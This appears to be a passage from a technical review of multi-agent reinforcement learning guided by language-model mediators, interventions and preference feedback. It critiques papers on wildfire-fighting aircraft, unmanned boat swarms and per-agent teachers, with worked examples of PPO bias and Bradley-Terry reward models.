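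The revised version of the paper, Siedler and Gemp (2026), sets an interval of 200 steps between interventions. A task typically takes about 120 steps, leaving the aircraft about 80 steps to fly by themselves. (The caption to the paper's diagram of the process gives the interval as 300 steps.) An episode of 3,000 steps therefore has 15 interventions, and the mediator is in control about 60% of the time. Siedler and Gemp describe the guidance as sparse, which is true of the messages but not of the overrides.

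In each training iteration, the aircraft fly with their current policies, and the mediator's actions replace theirs whenever a task is in force. PPO then compares the rewards that followed each action with the predicted rewards, adjusts the policies and updates its reward predictions. It treats overridden steps like all the others.

### Which controller did better

Without a controller, the aircraft earned an average reward of 238.34 per episode. With Llama as the mediator, they earned 376.18 (±21.98) under the rule-based controller and 331.22 (±39.88) under the natural-language controller, improvements of 58% and 39%. The gap between the controllers was much clearer in the reward for putting out burning trees, which was 15.76 (±1.76) with the rule-based controller and 6.73 (±0.81) with the natural-language one. The aircraft earned the highest total reward with Pharia as the mediator under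 the rule-based controller.

These scores support the 2026 abstract, which says the rule-based controller produced the strongest gains. The 2025 abstract ranked the natural-language controller first. The 2026 abstract does not explain the reversal, so it is unclear whether the cause was new training runs or a different reading of the old ones. The conclusion still says guidance by a language model surpassed the rule-based method, which contradicts the scores.

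Some of the strategies in the appendix may explain why the natural-language controller put out fewer burning trees. In one, Llama sent the three aircraft to the centre left, centre right and bottom left when the fire was in the bottom right. Pharia sometimes listed several destinations for the same aircraft. The rule-based controller's plan was crude but usually useful, because it sent every aircraft to a fire.

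The scores may also have favoured the simpler controller. Siedler and Gemp describe protecting the village as part of the task, but the training settings they list give zero weight to the penalty for fire near the village. An aircraft that stayed behind to guard the village would have received no reward for doing so. If all three aircraft go to their closest fire, each acts sensibly, but the village may be left unprotected.

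Siedler and Gemp also claim in both versions of the paper that early interventions help most. In the 2026 abstract, they write that these interventions speed up learning and raise final performance. However, they did not compare aircraft guided only early in training with aircraft guided only later. A rise in reward soon after training begins could also come directly from the mediator's steering, before the aircraft have learned anything.

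### Why overridden actions can mislead PPO

Siedler and Gemp say that their updates remain "fully on-policy", meaning that the agents learn from actions their own current policies have chosen. PPO relies on this assumption. For each action a in state s, it calculates an advantage A, the amount by which the return exceeded the prediction of a second network called the critic. It then adjusts the policy to maximise

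min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A ], where ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If A is positive, PPO makes the action more likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change that action's probability by more than about a fifth in one round. During an override in the wildfire loop, a is the mediator's action, but π_old(a | s) is still the probability that the aircraft's own policy would have chosen it.

For example, suppose an aircraft can only turn left or right, and both turns are equally good. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and turns right with probability p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), currently 0.1. A right turn changes θ in proportion to (1 − p)A, and a left turn in proportion to −pA, where A is the turn's estimated advantage. Now suppose the critic's prediction is 2 too low, so both turns appear to have an advantage of 2.

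| Who chooses the turn | Average push from right turns | Average push from left turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18 | −0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.18 | 0 |
| The mediator, always right | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The critic's error cancels out when the aircraft chooses its own actions. But if the critic's prediction is too low and the mediator always turns right, the aircraft learns to prefer right turns, although they are no better than left turns. If the prediction is too high, the aircraft learns to avoid the right turns it is being shown. A critic is least accurate at the start of training, when interventions are supposed to be most valuable.

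Even with a perfect critic, another problem would remain. PPO credits a right turn toward a fire with the rewards of the whole assisted flight, although the turn may lead to those rewards only because the mediator steers the aircraft for the next hundred steps. If the aircraft flew by itself after the same turn, it might miss the fire and leave the area.

An alternative is to record the action the agent proposed instead of the one the teacher carried out. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes this method for PPO agents with a safety controller that replaces dangerous actions. The probabilities are correct because the proposed action came from the agent's policy, but the agent gets credit for the consequences of an action it did not take. If an aircraft tries to leave the area and the mediator turns it toward a burning tree, the attempt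 to leave earns the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that an agent trained this way may never learn to avoid dangerous actions, so it still needs the safety controller after training.

Penalizing an agent for every intervention can discourage it from relying on a safety controller. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties improved training on two simulated control tasks. But a safety controller intervenes when the agent proposes something dangerous, while the wildfire mediator intervenes on a timer, so penalizing the mediator's interventions would punish good flying as well as bad.

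Krasowski and colleagues mention human feedback as one possible source of replacement actions. They also observe that learning directly from a replacement suits off-policy algorithms better. These algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that someone else chose, as the Space Cannons agents did from recordings of human play.

### Leaving out the overridden steps

Importance sampling is the usual way to correct for actions from another source. It multiplies each update by the probability that the agent would have chosen the action, divided by the probability that the teacher would have. This fails if the teacher always gives the same steering command in the same situation, because steering is continuous and a teacher that puts all its probability on one exact value has no probability density to divide by.

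Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the division by leaving the teacher's actions out of the update. They trained simulated walking and running robots with a recovery controller that takes over when a robot moves too far from a stable posture. Let mₜ be 1 if the robot chose its own action at step t and 0 if the recovery controller chose it, and let R be the return of the whole episode. The gradient of the expected return J is then the average over episodes of

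R · Σₜ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The rewards from overridden steps still count toward R, because the robot's earlier actions helped cause those steps. The recovery controller's actions in those steps add nothing to the gradient, because they do not depend on the robot's parameters, and changing the parameters does not change their probabilities.

On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, all ten training runs of the full method reached the researchers' threshold for success, but only two of ten did without the mask mₜ. The recovery controller often failed on this robot, with 8.7% of its interventions ending in a fall. The result shows that the bias can ruin training in some cases, so a claim that overrides improve learning needs a comparison with a masked version. It does not show how much the bias harmed the aircraft's training, where scores rose despite it.

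Masking also means that an aircraft would not learn to repeat the mediator's turns, although it could still learn from the places the mediator took it. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore added a term that makes the robot imitate the recovery controller, but only after successful recoveries. A similar filter for a team would have to judge success by the group's result, because an aircraft that reaches its assigned fire completes its own task but adds little for the team if the other two aircraft are already there.

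### What an override can teach that a reward cannot

A reward can strengthen only behaviour that agents have already tried. This is a serious limitation when a good result requires several agents to change at once, as with the earlier crate that takes two robots to lift. If each robot is at the crate 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are there on average only once in 400 steps. A teacher who can direct both robots can produce a successful lift on the first attempt, which gives the learning algorithm a success to reinforce. The wildfire mediator can do this because it assigns tasks to all three aircraft together. The hide-and-seek operator directs only one seeker at a time, so success still depends on what the other seekers do.

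An override can also convey details that would be hard to put into a reward. To reward an ambush, a designer would have to define one, including where each seeker should stand and when it should move, whereas the operator only has to recognise the opportunity and click.

What the agents learn, though, depends on how the algorithm uses the override. Siedler and Gemp present their method partly as a response to rewards that leave out something people want, but the aircraft still learn from the original reward. Suppose the mediator sends an aircraft to guard the village, which earns 0, when the critic predicts 5 from fighting the fire. The advantage is −5, so each time this happens, PPO makes the aircraft less likely to guard the village.

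The seekers in hide-and-seek have no reward that could conflict with the operator's clicks, so whatever the operator clicks becomes the target. The method can therefore teach a goal that nobody has written down, but it will reproduce the operator's mistakes just as easily.

### When the teacher leaves

Ji and colleagues tested the seekers without a human controlling them, which showed that the seekers had kept what they learned. Siedler and Gemp's reward curves appear to track performance during training, while the mediator was still steering the aircraft. If so, they measure how well the aircraft fly with help. Measuring what the aircraft have learned would require switching the mediator off, as Baumann and colleagues did with their planner.

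Agents are more likely to keep a skill after the teacher stops taking over if they can see the information the teacher used. Each seeker could see where its teammates were. The aircraft do not receive each other's positions, although another aircraft may sometimes appear in the camera image. Both controllers know where all three aircraft are. Suppose a controller always sends two aircraft to opposite sides of a fire, choosing the sides according to which aircraft is closer to which. An aircraft that cannot see its partner is sent left half the time and right half the time, and it cannot tell why. Even if both aircraft copy this pattern perfectly, they will end up on opposite sides only half the time once the controller is gone.

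A teacher could also withdraw gradually. The masked update of Daneshmand and colleagues improves a robot's performance with the recovery controller in place, and they expect to keep the controller after training. They prove a limit on the difference between the robot's return with the controller and without it, and this limit shrinks as the robot spends more time acting for itself. They therefore widen the range of postures in which the controller does not intervene as training proceeds. Similarly, the aircraft's teacher could lengthen the interval between interventions, from 200 steps to 400 and so on, and check that the team's score does not drop.

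### The teacher's workload in a larger team

The hide-and-seek operator can control at most one seeker at a time, which is a quarter of a team of four but only a twentieth of a team of twenty. The operator also has to notice when two seekers are about to get in each other's way, and the number of pairs grows from 6 in a team of four to 190 in a team of twenty. Ji and colleagues reduce the load by letting the operator ignore any seeker that is doing well enough. They suggest that a small group of people might guide a large swarm, but they did not test a team of more than four.

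Spoken or written strategies should scale better, because "approach the fire from several sides" is the same length for six aircraft as for three. The mediator does the extra work of deciding which aircraft goes where. Siedler and Gemp tested the rule-based controller on teams of three to six aircraft, and it beat no intervention at every size. The reward for putting out trees fell slightly as the teams grew, which they attribute to coordination difficulties.

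The length of training may be the bigger burden on a human teacher. PPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, so the teacher has to keep intervening for as long as the agents need guidance. If a person took 20 seconds to write each of the 15 instructions in an episode, guiding 100 episodes would take more than eight hours. The hide-and-seek operator needed only 40 minutes because an imitation learner can train on the same recordings many times.

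## Comparing the behaviour of a swarm of unmanned boats

A teacher who takes over an agent has to know what it should do and act in time, whereas someone who compares two recordings only has to recognise which is better and can do so afterwards. But a comparison does not specify an agent's next action, so a program first has to turn many comparisons into a reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

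Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each recording A a score r(A) and assumes that a teacher prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. It depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap it is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95, so the model assumes that teachers make fewer mistakes when one recording is clearly better.

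In practice the scores are unknown, so a neural network called the reward model learns them. Training minimises −log P for the choices the teacher made. Suppose the network gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. If the teacher prefers A, training raises r(A) and lowers r(B), each in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the teacher prefers B, the scores move the other way in proportion to 0.73. The correction is therefore larger when the network gave the teacher's choice a lower probability.

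The score of a recording is usually the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to its steps. Comparisons constrain this sum but not how it is distributed among the steps. A score of 8 could come from one step worth 8 or from four steps worth 2 each. In a team, it could also come from one agent or from all of them.

### Five boats and an island

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to a simulated swarm of unmanned boats. Five defenders protect an island from five attackers in a square of sea 3.4 km across. The attackers start at least 1.65 km from the centre and head straight for the island at 35 knots, reaching it in about a minute and a half. The defenders start near the island and travel at only 25 knots. Each second, a defender can turn 11.25 degrees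 to either side or hold its course. It wears down an attacker by staying within 150 metres of it. The defenders win if they stop all five attackers and lose if any attacker reaches the island.

The defenders first trained for 100 million steps with independent PPO, the same algorithm as the cooking team. They shared the rewards for interceptions and victory and the penalty for defeat, but each had its own penalty for running into the island. The resulting policy defended the island in 85.3% of episodes.

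It also did things that an operator might dislike. In one episode that the defenders won, three boats left their designated area, two crossed paths and risked a collision, and two others dealt with three attackers. Kim and colleagues wanted to correct such behaviour without asking operators to write a reward function, since much of what experts know is hard to put into a formula.

### Who judged the boats

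ChatGPT wrote a script that read the log of each episode and marked every defender as good or poor according to a fixed rule. Despite the paper's title, no person judged the boats, and ChatGPT did not assess the episodes itself. Kim and colleagues distinguished three levels of feedback and tested one rule at each.

| Level | Other examples | Rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Movement limits, basic protocols | Stay inside a designated circle |
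| Relations between agents | Area coverage, keeping formation | Do not cross another defender's path dangerously |
| The team | Tactical manoeuvres, positioning | One defender for each attacker, matched by distance |

The levels are meant to help a human evaluator organise observations. The training method handles all three in the same way.

If a script can check a rule, a designer could have written that rule directly into the reward. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can recover a known rule from good and poor marks. It leaves open whether the model could learn an expert's unspoken preferences, although learning them was the reason for using human feedback.

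The method pairs each boat marked good with each boat marked poor in the same episode. If D is the set of good boats and L the set of poor ones, the reward model minimises

− Σ log P(i ≻ j), over every i in D and every j in L

Two poor boats and three good ones thus give six comparisons. The model takes a boat's whole track and the other boats' tracks as input, and gives the boat a single score at the end of the episode. Kim and colleagues trained one model for each rule on 10,000 episodes. They then trained the original policy for another 10 million steps to maximise its original return plus λ times the new score, where λ sets the weight of the feedback. During the first 2 million steps, they let the critic, which predicts returns, adjust to the new reward.

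The formula produces no comparisons from an episode in which all five boats stay inside the circle, because L is then empty, or from one in which all five leave it, because D is then empty. The model therefore never learns directly that a team that stayed inside did better than a team that left. A model that scored each boat by its own position would still rank the two teams correctly. But because this model's input also includes the other boats, it could learn to score each boat relative to its teammates, and a boat's score could then rise when another boat did badly. Adding comparisons between episodes would rule this out.

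### Success and satisfaction after training

Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each rule. They then used the script that had produced the training labels to measure how well each policy satisfied its rule.

| Rule | Island defended, before | Island defended, after | Rule satisfied, before | Rule satisfied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | 85.3% | 84.7% | 67.7% | 72.4% |
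| Do not cross paths | 85.3% | 89.5% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| One defender per attacker | 85.3% | 88.7% | 51.6% | 59.9% |

The boats followed every rule more often, by 5 to 8 percentage points, although they still followed the crossing rule less than half the time. Defending the island also became easier under the crossing and assignment rules. Kim and colleagues explain this by a positive correlation between the original reward and the feedback score for these two rules (0.31 for crossing and 0.20 for assignment). The correlation was −0.22 for the circle rule, so staying inside the circle may hinder defence.

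These correlations are weak, and some of the improvement in defence might have come from extra training. The new policies trained for 10 million steps longer than the original one, and Kim and colleagues do not report how the original policy performs after another 10 million steps on the original reward alone.

The results depend heavily on the weight λ. At values up to 5, the boats satisfied the rules more often and defended the island about as well as before. At 25 and above, they never defended it successfully under either of the two rules for which the paper gives results. Satisfaction of the assignment rule eventually fell as well, while satisfaction of the circle rule kept rising. Boats can obey the circle rule perfectly without stopping any attackers, so the comparisons cannot replace the original reward.

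Kim and colleagues looked for the best λ for each rule, but did not train a policy to satisfy all three. The rules could easily conflict. A defender may have to leave the circle or cross a teammate's path to reach its attacker. Three judges, each satisfied with the policy for their own rule, would not have determined how the swarm should behave when it cannot follow all three rules.

### One verdict on the whole team

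Kim and colleagues also trained reward models on judgments of the whole team. For the circle, these models predicted preferences as accurately as the models trained on individual boats (99.9%). They were less accurate for crossing (80.6% compared with 99.3%) and assignment (84.0% compared with 94.7%). The researchers then dropped team-level feedback, so they did not test how much worse the boats would have performed with it.

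A judgement of the whole team is a poor guide to individual agents because it applies to all of them at once. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three agents. The team does better in the first of two recordings, but agent 3 does better in the second. A learner that imitates the preferred recording copies agent 3's worse performance and discards its better one.

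More comparisons can reduce the error, but the problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose that each boat behaves well in half of the recordings, independently of the others, and that a judge prefers the recording with more well-behaved boats, choosing at random if the numbers are equal. If a particular boat behaved well in only one of two recordings, the judge prefers that recording 75% of the time with five boats, but only 63% with twenty, which is not much better than chance.

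*Decoding Global Preferences* (2024) keeps the team verdict and has the reward model divide the credit. Its network, MAPT, uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to estimate which moments and which agents contributed to a preference. Kou and colleagues tested MAPT on a difficult map of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. The rewards it predicted did not match the true ones. Kou and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but the difficulty is real because many divisions of credit can fit the same verdicts.

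### Judging agents separately

An evaluator can instead judge the agents individually. *DPM*, a 2024 workshop paper by Kang, Lee and Yun, combined comparisons of whole recordings with comparisons of individual agents' contributions. A language model, GPT-4o, ranked the agents' actions at every time step. In StarCraft, this did significantly better than the other methods tested. But it requires a detailed written description of each game and a very large number of judgments. Two recordings of five agents over 300 steps contain 600 moments to rank, and each ranking covers ten pairs of agents.

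Kou and colleagues reduce the judge's work by comparing each agent only with itself. For every pair of recordings, a judge says which team did better and in which recording each agent did better. A network learns from these labels how much weight to give each agent. The agents then learn to act more like the preferred recording, where the good agents count most, and less like the rejected one. The method reverses the weights for the rejected recording so that the poor agents count most. Otherwise it would push the agents away from the best play in that recording. On one map with low-quality recordings, the average return was 9.46 with the reversal and 6.82 without it.

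In 19 of 24 datasets, the method had a higher average return than an established algorithm trained on the true rewards, though some differences were tiny. Scripts supplied all the labels. They based the team labels on the true rewards, but the labels for individual agents depended only on whether a stronger or weaker policy had controlled the agent, so an agent with the weaker policy was labelled worse even when it played well. A person watching the recordings would not know which policy controlled each agent and would have to judge how well it played.

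In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to compare an agent's situation before and after each move. They begin with the problem that a helpful move by one agent and a harmful move by another can cancel out, so that the team's position seems neither better nor worse. Their method, called LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment), therefore asks for a separate judgment from each agent's point of view. The description labels that agent "ego" and the others "teammate". A Bradley-Terry model turns the judgments into a score σᵢ for each situation oᵢ that agent i may observe, and the agent's reward for a move is

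rᵢ = σᵢ(situation after) − σᵢ(situation before)

Repeating each query reduces the effect of inconsistent answers from the language model. If it prefers the later situation in 9 out of 10 queries, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) between the two situations' scores, so the reward is about 2.2. With 6 out of 10 the reward is about 0.4, and with 5 out of 10 it is zero. Repeated queries do not help when the language model makes the same mistake every time.

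The reward resembles the potential-based bonus in the discussion of Space Cannons, which cannot change which policy is best for a single agent. But Lin and colleagues leave out the discount factor and give an agent that stays still a reward of zero. If a teammate's move worsens a waiting agent's situation, the waiting agent receives no deduction, but it can earn a reward later by restoring the situation. This reward could therefore change which policy is best.

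One of the test tasks used by Lin and colleagues shows why a judge needs to consider the team even when rating one agent. Two agents have to reach different switches to unlock a door. If each waits to see where the other is going, or keeps changing direction in response, neither reaches a switch. The researchers tell the language model to assume that the teammate will make the best move for the team, so an agent that goes to its switch earns a reward even if its partner dithers. This is like rewarding an attack on the strong ship in Space Cannons whether or not the partner joins in. The assumption encourages each agent to do its part, but it also rewards an agent for sticking to a plan that its partner has abandoned.

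Lin and colleagues report that agents trained with LCA learned faster and earned higher returns than agents with hand-written individual rewards, even when smaller, less accurate language models supplied the rankings. They tested the method in grid worlds and a game where agents move pistons to push a ball.

The methods demand very different amounts of judging. The table shows the number of judgments for two recordings of five agents over 300 steps.

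| Method | What the judge compares | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Team verdict | The two recordings | 1 |
| Kou and colleagues | The two recordings, and each agent with itself | 6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Each agent with a rule | 10 |
| DPM | The two recordings, and the agents with one another at every step | 601 rankings |
| LCA | Each agent's situation before and after a move | Up to 3,000, before repetitions |

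### What the recordings have to show

Even perfect judgments are of limited use if the recordings leave out important situations. Natalia Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to find a Nash equilibrium for agents whose rewards may differ, using a fixed set of recordings and preferences without further play. They proved that recordings of the equilibrium alone are not enough. Their guarantee requires "unilateral coverage", meaning that the data must also show what happens when any one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others stick to it.

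The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games used in the experiments with Baumann and colleagues' planner illustrate the reason. They differ only in what an agent earns by defecting alone.

| Outcome | Agent 1's reward, Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent 1's reward, Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 4 | 2 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

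Suppose that the recordings only show both agents cooperating or both defecting. In either game, a judge who considers agent 1's interests prefers mutual cooperation with a probability of 0.88, because agent 1's payoffs differ by 2. However many of these comparisons we collect, we cannot tell which game the agents are playing, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt and not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If we add a recording in which agent 1 defects alone, a modest number of comparisons would be enough to tell, because the judge prefers this recording to mutual cooperation with a probability of 0.73 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.27 in the Stag Hunt.

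If five boats each choose one of three headings once, there are 243 joint choices. Unilateral coverage requires recordings of only 11 of them, namely one equilibrium and the 10 departures from it by a single boat. But whoever collects the recordings does not know the equilibrium in advance, and so has to include a wide variety of play in the hope of covering it.

An equilibrium may also not be what the people responsible want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both players would do better by cooperating. In the earlier example of the crate that takes two robots to lift, it is also an equilibrium for both robots to stay away. Recordings in which only one robot at a time changes its behaviour would confirm this, but would not show that the two could lift the crate together. A system-wide goal with interdependent parts therefore also requires recordings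 in which several agents change their behaviour together.

Natalia Zhang and colleagues added two terms to make learning from preferences work better in practice. The first penalises squared differences between the rewards that the model predicts at neighbouring steps. For a total reward of 8 over four steps, it favours 2, 2, 2, 2 over 8, 0, 0, 0. This suits behaviour that matters at every step, such as keeping inside a circle, but it could spread the credit for a single decisive interception over neighbouring steps. The second term makes the agents pessimistic by lowering the reward for behaviour that is rare in the recordings, where the model has the least evidence.

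Their experiments supported the theory about coverage. A program derived the preferences from the agents' returns, so human inconsistency played no part.

Nika and colleagues, who allow for some corrupted preferences, identify another requirement. Their first result assumes that the recordings thoroughly cover how the environment responds to the agents' actions, which ordinary reinforcement learning from recordings also needs. It also assumes thorough coverage of the differences between the recordings that the judge compares. If both recordings in every pair contained exactly two near-collisions, for example, the judgments could not show how much near-collisions matter, however many pairs the judge compared.

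### Learning without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then training agents on it gives errors two chances to enter, since the agents may exploit mistakes in the model. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, removed the separate model. They used the fact that a reward can be worked out from the values of actions and states:

r(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here Q is the value of the joint action **a**, and V is the value of the state that follows. V is a kind of smoothed maximum of Q that gives more weight to actions that are common in the recordings. Bui and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward, so that the comparisons train Q directly. The policy then follows from Q without another round of reinforcement learning:

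π(**a** | s) = μ(**a** | s) exp[ (Q(s, **a**) − V(s)) / β ]

where μ is how often the recorded agents chose the action and β controls how closely the new policy stays to them. If two joint actions are equally common and have values of 2 and 0, the policy chooses the better one 88% of the time when β is 1. A larger β would bring this closer to the original 50%.

The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, so O-MAPL gives each agent its own value function and combines these into Q as a weighted sum. Each agent can then use its own function to choose actions. Bui and colleagues chose a weighted sum because more flexible combinations tend to overfit small datasets, and because it makes the training objective convex, so the optimisation is stable.

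The weighted sum can fail when agents depend on one another. Suppose that lifting the crate takes both robots and is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. If the sum is 0 when neither robot goes to the crate and 0 when either goes alone, it must also be 0 when both go, because each robot adds a fixed amount regardless of what the other does. The sum therefore cannot represent the value of lifting the crate, which is the most important value in this task.

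O-MAPL did better than existing methods in StarCraft and in tasks where several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. It learned from preferences generated by rules and language models.

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons even though the environment provides a reward, which comes only at the end of an episode. It derives preferences from these final rewards, or from a language model that compares the recordings when their features are easy to describe, and trains the agents on them as they play. A preference is less sensitive to noise than the reward, but it doesn't record how much better one team did. A team that scored 10 is preferred to one that scored 9 in the same way as to one that scored 1.

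### How much a person would have to watch

A human judge could hardly have replaced the script in the boat study. If an episode lasts about a minute and a half, watching 10,000 of them takes 250 hours, or 25 hours at ten times the speed. Kou and colleagues used only 500 labelled pairs on each map. With five agents, these pairs require 3,000 judgments. At ten seconds each, that is a little over eight hours of work, which a small group of people could do.

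People would also make different mistakes from those a script makes. Kim and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels, and the accuracy of their reward model for assignment fell only from 94.7% to 91.0%, but they did not train boats with these noisier models. Random changes also do not imitate consistent disagreement between people, such as two people who watch a near-collision may have about which boat should have given way.

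In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023), twenty people without specialist training played a cooking game as teammates of a program. All of them completed the task when they followed a fixed plan. When they had to adapt to the program instead, they took longer over each move and reported more frustration.

Preferences are harder to use in such a mixed team because the person judges recordings that include their own actions. The person cannot act in all of the millions of training steps, so the program has to simulate their actions in the rest. Bhambri and colleagues had their program use random actions once it reached its limit on real ones. The person would then compare two recordings in which their own actions were random, and might prefer one because of those actions rather than the program's.

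## A separate teacher for each agent

A teacher who compares recordings of five boats has to watch all five. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, divide this work among several teachers. In their method, MAGPIE (Multi-AGent Preference-Integrated lEarning), each agent has its own teacher, who compares recordings by how well that agent does its job and contributes to the team. Unlike the method of Kou and colleagues, MAGPIE does not use judgments of the whole team. It estimates what each teacher values, adds up the estimates, and trains the team on the total.

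The method is meant for teams whose members do different jobs. DPM ranks agents against one another, which makes little sense if one agent can only send messages and another can only move.

### How MAGPIE works

A teacher receives two recordings of equal length and says which is better as far as its own agent is concerned, or calls it a tie. The recordings show the whole team, because an agent's contribution depends on what the others are doing. For each agent i, a reward model r̂ᵢ(s, **a**) learns from these answers through the Bradley-Terry formula. The team's reward at every step is then

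r̂(s, **a**) = r̂₁(s, **a**) + r̂₂(s, **a**) + … + r̂ₙ(s, **a**)

The agents train on this number as if it were a reward from the environment. Mu and colleagues use QMIX, an algorithm that learns a value estimate for each agent and combines the estimates into a team value that never falls when any agent's estimate rises.

Every 500 iterations, the program draws 300 pairs of recordings for each agent, asks the agent's teacher to compare them and retrains the agent's reward model. It then recalculates the rewards for all past steps in memory so the agents can keep learning from them. Because the recordings come from recent play, the teachers judge situations the agents currently encounter. At ten seconds per comparison, each round would take a human teacher 50 minutes.

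### What the proofs assume

Mu and colleagues start with an idealised procedure that tries a new policy for one agent while the others keep theirs, and adopts it if that agent's teacher prefers the result. The procedure goes through the agents until no teacher prefers any alternative. According to Theorem 1, it ends in a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. Every approved change raises the team's expected return, so the procedure never returns to an earlier combination of policies. Because the number of combinations is finite, it must eventually stop, and it stops only when no agent can improve the team's return by changing only its own policy.

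The full set of proofs rests on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each teacher's preferences are consistent and never go round in a circle |
| 2 | Every agent has a teacher who can supply such preferences |
| 3 | A true team reward exists and stays within fixed limits |
| 4 | A teacher prefers a change in its agent's policy exactly when the change raises the team's expected return |
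| 5 | Each teacher's preferences follow the total of some individual reward rᵢ |
| 6 | The true team reward is a smooth function of the individual rewards |
| 7 | When a change that the teacher prefers raises one agent's individual return, the other agents together lose less than that agent gains |

Assumption 4 requires a teacher to approve of an agent's change only if the whole system benefits. The difference reward meets this condition by calculation, but the teacher has to judge from a recording alone. This would be difficult even for an attentive teacher, because a better policy can produce a worse recording through bad luck.

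The recordings also have to be long. If γ is 0.99, the team's reward lies between −1 and 1, and the returns of any two recordings differ by at least 1, the paper's formula requires 528 steps. The experiments used between 3 and 20. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions of Theorem 1 are idealised and impractical. They present it as a proof of what is possible in principle and rely on other theorems to support the method they use.

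Theorem 2 states that if the reward models match the teachers' preferences perfectly, any joint policy that maximises the sum of the agents' individual returns is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. If it were not, some agent could raise the team's true return by changing its policy alone. Its teacher would prefer this change (Assumption 4), so the agent's individual return would rise (Assumption 5), and the others would lose less than the agent gained (Assumption 7). The sum would therefore rise, which is impossible because it was already at its maximum.

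Mu and colleagues consider Assumption 7 reasonable for cooperative tasks, because a teacher who values collaboration is unlikely to prefer behaviour that badly harms teammates. But a teacher can cause harm without noticing it.

### A stage that works too fast

In an example production line with two stages, stage one passes on 5 items per step if it works fast or 3 if it works slowly, and stage two can finish 3 per step. The buffer between them holds 10 items. If stage one works fast, the buffer gains 2 items per step and is full after five steps. After that, 2 items are wasted per step. The system-wide goal is to maximize a score that adds 0.5 for every finished item and subtracts 1 for every wasted one.

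Suppose the teacher for stage one favours speed and assigns 0.5 to each item passed on, while the teacher for stage two assigns 0.5 to each finished item and −1 to each item wasted at the buffer. The table shows the undiscounted totals over 20 steps.

| | Stage one slow | Stage one fast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items passed on | 60 | 100 | +40 |
| Items finished | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Items wasted | 0 | 30 | +30 |
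| Stage one's individual return | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Stage two's individual return | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Sum of the individual returns | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| System-wide goal | 30 | 0 | −30 |

Assumption 4 fails because the teacher for stage one prefers the fast recording even though the system-wide goal drops by 30. Assumption 7 fails because stage two loses 30 while stage one gains only 20. In the idealised procedure, stage one would switch to working fast, since only its own teacher judges the change. The sum is still higher when stage one works slowly, because the other teacher's objection outweighs stage one's gain.

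To judge stage one, its teacher would need to see how full the buffer is, how fast stage two can work and how many items go to waste. Working fast does no harm while the buffer has room, so the same action may deserve approval in the second step and disapproval in the eighth. The recording also has to include the steps in which working fast causes waste. A five-step recording that begins with an empty buffer shows 15 finished items and no waste at either speed, while one that begins with a full buffer shows 10 wasted items if stage one works fast.

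A teacher who took all this into account would in effect be scoring the system-wide goal. When the agents' jobs depend on one another, giving each agent its own teacher therefore saves less effort than it seems to, because each teacher can concentrate on one agent's choices but still has to understand the whole line.

Sometimes no teacher will object to a harmful choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two rescuers who each choose one of two doors, with a victim behind one of them. Each rescuer has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, the rescuers average −0.4 by following their signals and 0 by always entering the same agreed door. If the penalty is only 2, following their signals is much better, with an average of 5.36. A teacher who watches one rescuer would probably approve of following such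 a reliable signal in both cases. Adding the two teachers' judgments would not correct the mistake, because both would make it.

### The scale of each teacher's judgments

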